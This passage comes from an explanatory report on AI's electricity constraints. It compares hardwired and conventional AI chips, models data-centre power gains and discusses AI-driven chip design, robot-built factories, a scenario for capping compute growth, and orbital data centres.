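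A chip can also save energy if one model's weights are built into its circuits. This is possible because the weights don't change during inference, as *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) points out. The chip is still CMOS, but it can't run other models.

*From LLM to Silicon* (2026) estimates that reading a bit takes about 20 picojoules from a GPU's external memory and 0.5 from permanent memory on the chip. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has 64 billion bits, so reading all of them takes 1.3 joules from external memory and 0.03 joules on the chip. Batching requests from 100 users cuts the GPU's energy use for these reads to 0.013 joules per token. Hardwiring the weights into the chip therefore saves the most energy for a single user and much less in a busy data centre.

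The start-up Taalas has built such a chip, the HC1, which runs a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the chip is about ten times faster than GPUs and uses about a tenth of the power. In the table, energy per token is power divided by speed.

| Chip | Tokens per second | Power | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | 16,960 | 250 W | 0.015 J |
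| Nvidia H200, serving one user | 230 | 700 W | 3.0 J |
| Nvidia H200, serving many users | 12,000 | 700 W | 0.058 J |

The HC1's advantage is 200-fold in the comparison with one user and fourfold in the comparison with many. The last row is only a rough guide because it comes from a forum comment by dust42, who cites Nvidia's figures for a different and somewhat larger model. If the HC1 can process several users' requests at once, its advantage is greater than fourfold.

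*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) predicts that a chip with a model's weights built into its metal wiring would be 1,047 times as energy-efficient as an H100, but nobody has built such a chip.

TSMC makes the HC1 on its 6-nanometre process, and the chip needs no high-bandwidth memory, so it avoids two of the industry's worst shortages. That may appeal to buyers as much as the energy saving. The chipmaker AMD announced in August that it was buying Taalas, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that the terms are undisclosed and that anything beyond a small adjustment to the model requires a new chip.

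That inflexibility is a drawback because models improve so quickly. Willison (2026) noted in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the Llama model was 19 months old when Taalas announced the HC1. If energy per AI task keeps falling tenfold a year, the rate the IEA estimates, general-purpose chips running newer models will erase a fourfold advantage in about seven months and a 200-fold one in a little over two years. 华尔街见闻 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that Taalas can produce a chip for a new model in two months. If so, hardwiring could suit a popular model that stays in use for a year or more, but the owner would have to keep buying new chips.

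Size is another limit. The HC1 is about as large as an H100 die, and a trillion-parameter model would need around 125 HC1s. Like flash-based chips, HC1s can't be used for training or most experiments.

### A moving target

A new technology has to beat the CMOS chips on sale when it reaches volume production. If that takes seven years and CMOS chips improve by 40% a year, those chips will be about ten times (1.4⁷) better than the ones on sale when development started.

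| Annual gain in CMOS efficiency | After 3 years | After 7 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, about what TSMC's next process provides by itself | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 28%, from the H100 to Rubin at 8 bits | 2.1 times | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 40%, leading AI chips | 2.7 times | 10.5 times | 29 times |

Seven years is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a new way of making chips. Longer lithography masks are a much smaller change, and TSMC and ASML don't expect them to be ready for production until 2033. New designs take less time when existing fabs can make them. Taalas had a working demonstration about three years after it was founded. Normal Computing plans its third chip for late 2027 or early 2028, less than three years after its first.

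New kinds of chip that use CMOS also benefit from better transistors, which makes it easier for them to keep up with conventional chips. The HC1, for example, could improve a good deal just by moving from 6-nanometre to 3-nanometre transistors. Superconducting circuits can't use those improvements. AI is also helping to improve conventional chips. OpenAI said in November that its models had optimised circuits in its inference chip, Jalapeño.

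### The rest of the data centre

Even a chip that used no energy would leave most of a data centre's power use in place. The increase in output from a fixed power supply is:

gain in output = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ improvement)

The gain in work per site depends on the share of the site's power that the new technology affects and on the improvement, which is how many times less energy that part uses. AI chips take about 40% of a site's peak power. If they used no power at all, the site could do 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as much work with the same power supply.

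That 40% includes the memory stacks beside the processor, which many of the alternatives would still need. *From LLM to Silicon* puts the stacks' power use at about 150 watts per GPU, or a fifth of an H200's power. The table is based on Epoch AI's breakdown of power use and the assumption that everything else grows in proportion to the work.

| What uses less energy | Share of power | Gain if it uses a tenth | Gain if it uses none |
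|---|---|---|---|
| Processors only | 32% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Processors and their memory | 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| The same, with a matching cut in cooling | 57% | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |
| Whole servers, with a matching cut in cooling | 88% | 4.8 times | 8.2 times |

Cooling should fall at least partly in line with the heat the chips give off, so the third row is the most realistic for a technology that replaces the whole AI chip. The last row shows why a chip that also removes the need for other processors and links can be worth much more than one that only does arithmetic efficiently.

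For a site to do 50% more work than it could with the CMOS chips available in seven years, the new chips would have to use one-sixth as much energy as those chips, if nothing else changed. CMOS chips will be about ten times as efficient by then, so the new chips would have to be about 63 times as efficient as today's CMOS chips. If the energy used for cooling fell in proportion, 25 times would be enough. No measured result on an AI model shows an advantage that large over a well-used data-centre GPU.

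### When a switch would pay

If CMOS improvement slows to 12% a year, the new chips would need to be only 13 times as efficient as today's, or about 5 times if cooling fell too. Several alternatives could plausibly achieve that. An investor who expects CMOS to slow sharply in the early 2030s therefore has a reason to fund them now, even though they can't compete today.

The power shortage would also have to last. A new chip that used a tenth of the energy would raise a site's output by about 56%, or more with savings on cooling. The owner of a site with 1 GW of computing equipment could get the same increase by adding 0.56 GW of on-site power for about $2.8 billion, based on figures from Holbrook and colleagues, plus the cost of the extra chips to use it. On-site generation is proven, and turbines ordered today should arrive before a new manufacturing technology does. If electricity becomes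 the tighter limit in 2028 but suppliers catch up by 2033, a technology started now would arrive just as buyers stopped needing it.

Power could stay scarce because of slow permits, local opposition or limits on gas. The most efficient chip would then be worth a large premium at every site with no spare power. If the industry adds 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, as the IEA expects, raising their output by 56% with more on-site power would cost about $56 billion a year. Spending on that scale could pay for new fabs, but someone would have to commit the money years before knowing whether a new chip technology works, whereas a power station is a safe purchase.

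Investors have committed little so far. Fortune (2026) reports that Normal Computing, which says it aims to solve AI's "energy crisis", raised $50 million in a round led by Samsung's venture fund. That sum is about an eighth of the price of one of ASML's newest lithography machines. It is enough to design chips for existing fabs, but not to build a new kind of fab.

Buyers would also need model designs to stabilize. A hardwired chip makes sense only if the same weights will stay useful for a year or more. Extropic's and Intel's chips can load new weights, but they work best with models designed for them, so developers would have to give up designs they have spent years refining for GPUs. Growth in inference makes a switch more likely, because a company can justify a special chip for a model that a billion people use. Coles cites a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that inference will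 rise from half of AI computing in 2025 to two-thirds in 2026. Researchers, however, need hardware that can run whatever they try next.

On present evidence, chipmakers are unlikely to move away from CMOS completely before the early 2030s. The alternatives that need new factories have no measured advantage on the models that AI companies run, and the most mature alternatives are still CMOS. A power shortage is more likely to lead data centres to add specialised CMOS chips, such as hardwired or digital in-memory designs, alongside GPUs. These chips could take over some of the steady, high-volume inference, where even a fourfold energy saving would matter at a site that can't get more power.

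## What if AI designs the chips and robots build the factories?

Most forecasts of AI's electricity use assume that people will keep designing the chips and building the fabs and power stations. If AI systems and robots took over that work, chips could become more efficient sooner, and the supply of chips and power could grow much faster than it does now.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips. Each loop makes AI more capable, and so better at the same work.

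| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt fabs and make the new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 10^5 times on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the odds don't account for regulation or war. For the software figure, Forethought assumes that training an AI as capable as a top human expert takes 10^29 FLOP, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10^5-fold improvement, and Forethought guesses that better data and algorithms could add another factor of 10^7. The chip technology figure is how much chips could improve before reaching Landauer's limit, but CMOS chips can improve only about 150-fold from Nvidia's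 Rubin.

Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much each doubling of research effort achieves. Suppose that every time the total effort so far doubles, efficiency doubles r times, and that AI's research effort grows in step with efficiency. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Forethought's central estimate for software is r = 1.2, which makes each doubling take 11% less time than the one before. But the range is 0.4 to 3.6, and at 0.4 each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, so the loop soon stalls. The estimate also assumes that thinking alone is enough to advance software research, but a shortage of compute for experiments could hold it back.

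For chips, each past doubling of all research inputs has produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. At r = 5, each doubling would take 43% less time than the one before. Forethought expects a lower r, partly because AI would replace the researchers but not their laboratories. The historical figure may also overstate how much the loop would help a site short of power, because it measures FLOP per dollar, and FLOP per joule has improved more slowly in some periods.

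### What each loop does to electricity use

Energy enters the loops through another simple product:

useful work per second = power × FLOP per joule × useful work per FLOP

Better software raises the last term, and better chips raise the middle one. Adding more chips helps only if the power supply also grows or the new chips replace worse ones.

A company with a fixed supply of power should therefore spend on software first, since it improves every chip already running. Software that got 10% more work out of the world's 30 GW of AI chips would match the output of 3 GW of new capacity. At about $29 billion per gigawatt for buildings, racks and on-site power, that capacity would cost about $87 billion to build. A better chip design doesn't help until a fab has made the chips and an owner is willing to remove older ones that still work.

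When the power supply can grow, efficiency and construction reinforce each other. More efficient chips make each new gigawatt more valuable, so money goes into fabs and power stations as well. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that fabs cost little compared with what companies already pay for AI hardware, and that Nvidia could subsidise a new process node. Time is scarcer than money. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, investment in removing bottlenecks could push demand above the agency's highest case after 2030.

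### AI in chip design today

The chip technology loop has already started in a small way. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken Jalapeño, their inference chip, from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the fab, in nine months. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the hiring of the team. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 to 24 months as normal. AI accounts for only part of the time saved, since Broadcom also reuses circuits from other chips, as the same article notes.

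According to OpenAI's figures, AI shrank the chip's matrix engine by 10% and its vector units by 8%. Those blocks are only part of the die, so the number of chips per wafer rises by a smaller percentage. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI designed for work per watt because data centre power limits the company more than money or floor space does. The revised Jalapeño does 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 19 trillion per joule. Rubin does 15 trillion per joule when running at 2.3 kW, and roughly matches Jalapeño when running at 1.8 kW.

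In tests on real models, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than any published result for Rubin. OpenAI supplied those numbers, though SemiAnalysis staff watched the runs in its laboratory. The tests used single requests with 8,000-token prompts, which are much easier to tune for than an agent's long conversations.

OpenAI started the design in mid-2024 and plans to make most of the chips towards the end of 2027, about three and a half years later. Even if AI had finished the design instantly, the remaining steps would have taken more than two years.

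Start-ups report more dramatic results that nobody has yet tested in silicon. Architect Labs announced in August that two people had written a specification for an AI accelerator, and that its AI system had designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. The design runs on a programmable chip, so testing it can't show how much power a dedicated chip would use. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that a processor designed by agents did 4.59 times as much work per watt in simulation-stage tests as a simple core that handles instructions strictly in order, or 3.83 times without AI tuning of the programs. Such simple cores are easy to outperform, and they aren't what AI data centres use.

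The tools are spreading anyway. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, plans to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Ricursive Intelligence trained a language model to run its own chip-design platform, and presents a version of it in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. In *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, Huxiu expects AI to cut design cycles from 18 to 24 months to less than a year. It identifies data as the main obstacle, because chip companies hold most real designs and don't want to train a competitor.

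Improving the manufacturing process is harder to automate than designing a chip for an existing process. If a trial wafer takes three months to make and the next trial depends on its result, engineers get four rounds a year however quickly AI analyses the data. They can test many variants in each round, and better simulation might make some trials unnecessary. Forethought adds that much of the skill passes from master to apprentice without being written down, and that ASML's research improves chips only after it has been built into a machine and the machine has been installed in a fab.

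### How many more chips could the Earth power?

Forethought gets its figure of 10^5 for chip production by multiplying two possible increases. It estimates that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy capture about 3,000-fold. The product is 300,000.

The first number is out of date. AI's share was about 0.5% in 2025, based on the IEA's figures, and Gartner's forecast implies about 0.8% in 2026. The table keeps 20%, the middle of Forethought's range, as the ceiling.

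| Starting point | AI's share of electricity | Growth left in the share | Times 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's estimate | 0.2% | 100 times | 300,000 |
| 2025 | 0.5% | 40 times | 120,000 |
| 2026 | 0.8% | 25 times | 75,000 |

About sixteen of the original eighteen doublings remain. Some of the drop is a correction rather than growth, because AI's share was already around 0.3% in 2024.

The remaining margin is less comfortable than the figure of 75,000 suggests. If AI's electricity use keeps growing by 50 to 70% a year while the world's total grows by 3%, AI will reach a 20% share in six to nine years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the whole electricity supply. At 3% a year, a 3,000-fold increase would take about 270 years.

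The 3,000 is also a physical limit that takes very little account of engineering. The world uses electricity at an average rate of 3.7 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much is 11,000 terawatts. Panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity would average about 37 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface. Supplying 11,000 terawatts would take 300 million square kilometres of panels, twice the planet's land area. Covering 1% of the land would give about 15 times today's electricity. With 20% of that electricity, AI could use roughly 375 times as much as it does in 2026, which is two orders of magnitude short of Forethought's figure.

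### Robots that build power stations and fabs

Growth of 3% a year reflects the number of people and machines available to build things. Those who expect an "industrial explosion" argue that robots could raise this rate, because robots can build more robots as well as power stations and fabs.

They expect it to begin with AI directing human workers. Physical output might rise about tenfold if AI made typical workers as productive as the best (about a twofold gain) and ran firms as well as the best-run ones (threefold), and if office workers moved into manual jobs (twofold). Robots would then replace the workers. The world's robot population last took six years to double, but it might double in about one year with plenty of AI to control the robots.

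Two calculations support that figure. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its own buildings and equipment each year, so it could in principle reproduce them in two years, and better management might halve that time. In the second calculation, a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night at twice the pace of an average worker does $240,000 of work a year, which pays for its construction in five months. Building new factories for the robots, rather than renting space in old ones, lengthens the payback time to a year or two, and saving on human labour shortens it to about a year.

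The first calculation is too optimistic at the start because it leaves out the mines, ports and power stations that factories rely on, and it counts food and medicines as output even though they can't be used to build factories.

Construction delays matter as well. Suppose industry makes its own value in new equipment every year, reinvests all of it, and each new plant takes a fixed time to build. The plants opening today come from a smaller industry, the one that existed when construction began, so the growth rate g satisfies:

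g = e^(−g × delay)

| Delay before a plant produces anything | Example of a similar delay today | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8 months |
| 6 months | The fastest robot factories in China | 12 months |
| 1 year | Most new factories in China | 15 months |
| 2 years | New factories in the West | 20 months |
| 3 years | A slow fab, or the wait for a gas turbine | 24 months |

Delays of this length slow an industrial explosion without preventing it. But doubling every 24 months means growing by about 40% a year, whereas AI's power capacity has recently doubled every year. Today's growth comes mostly from moving existing resources to AI, such as wafers that used to go into phones. Robots would matter most once few such resources were left to move.

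If experience also made robots cheaper, growth would speed up. The argument's supporters expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubles after every three, and the population starts by doubling once a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the total time stays under six years however many doublings follow. No real industry can grow like that, so land, energy or materials must eventually limit growth.

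Denain and Rivière (2026) give a more down-to-earth estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, which supposes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière think making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million a year would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's largest factories.

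The precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb, is the part most likely to run short. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if no other industry bought reducers. Wartime records suggest that effort can overcome such bottlenecks, but that it takes time. During the Second World War, the growth rate of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, while synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing.

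Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that build robots, so their numbers don't rule out an industrial explosion. The numbers do make it unlikely that one will relieve the power shortage before the early 2030s. Ten million robots, each doing the work of six people, would replace 60 million workers out of the billions who do physical work. That is enough labour to build a great many power stations, but the holdups at present are mostly turbines, transformers, lithography machines, permits and grid connections. Robots might eventually make the machines, but communities could still refuse to host power stations. Forethought expects robot-built growth to favour countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

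### Growth under an agreed limit

*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project by several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, describes what they think should happen rather than what they think will. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to share AI research openly. As Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise it, the economy still grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and countries use tradable compute permits to cap growth at one doubling a year. If the agreement collapses, governments are supposed to destroy the data centres built under it so that nobody can race ahead with ten or a hundred times as much compute as before.

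If the world economy grew by 85% in a year and electricity use grew at the same rate, the world would need about 27,000 TWh more electricity that year, nearly 30 times what 3% growth adds. Only something like the robot industry described above could supply that. Speakers on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* project 10% annual growth by 2035, and expect economists and AI researchers to call that insane for opposite reasons.

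One online commenter noticed that the scenario holds back better algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through more compute. If so, the agreement would slow the software loop, which needs no extra power, and rely on the loop that needs the most power. Another commenter prefers to restrict compute and let algorithms improve. This would use far less electricity but make it harder to control who can build a powerful model.

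### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the limits on building data centres on the ground by putting them in orbit. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time, needs no grid connection and has no neighbours who might object. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. It eventually wants clusters of satellites that fly close together and exchange data by laser, and says a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years.

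Launch cost is the first obstacle. Musk has suggested satellites that provide 100 kW of computing per tonne, so 1 GW would weigh 10,000 tonnes. At $3,000 per kilogram, roughly the price on a full Falcon 9 rocket, launching it would cost $30 billion, more than the buildings and racks for a gigawatt on the ground. Google thinks the price could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would cut the launch cost to $2 billion, a little less than five years of electricity at Houston's prices. These estimates all assume 100 kW per tonne, and satellites five times as heavy would cost five times as much to launch.

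Even at the lower launch price, putting data centers in orbit saves little money, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. The main attraction is speed, since a gigawatt of H100s that waits a year for power loses about $15 billion in rent. A company facing a two-year wait might therefore pay even today's launch price, but it would first have to rule out gas engines, which are available now and can be repaired by a technician.

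Heat is less of a problem than people often assume, but it does take space. With no air or water to carry the heat away, a satellite must radiate it:

heat radiated per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature⁴

A radiator at 60°C, or 333 kelvin, with an emissivity of 0.9 gives off about 630 watts per square metre from each side. Shedding one gigawatt of heat takes 0.8 square kilometres of two-sided radiator, before allowing for heat from the Sun and the Earth. Generating that much power takes about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. At 100°C the radiator could be more than a third smaller, but hot chips leak more current and wear out sooner.

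Radiation can flip bits in a chip and slowly damage it. Google put one of its TPUs in a proton beam and found that the high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part. The memory began to show errors at a dose of 2,000 rads, nearly three times what Google expects a shielded chip to receive in five years. That is encouraging for inference, where a rare wrong token does little harm. A long training run is more vulnerable because it uses thousands of chips together, and one failure can stop them all.

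Chip efficiency matters even more in orbit than at a full site on the ground, because every kilowatt requires launching more solar panels and radiators. An H100 and its share of the other equipment weigh 14 kg, which costs $42,000 to launch at today's price, more than the chip itself costs. Chips for space should also tolerate errors and heat, and include spare circuits to replace those that fail.

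The chips would still come from the same fabs. Musk has talked of adding 100 GW of computing capacity a year in orbit. That would take 27 launches a day at 100 tonnes per rocket, and about 6 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, nearly five times as many as TSMC made in 2025.
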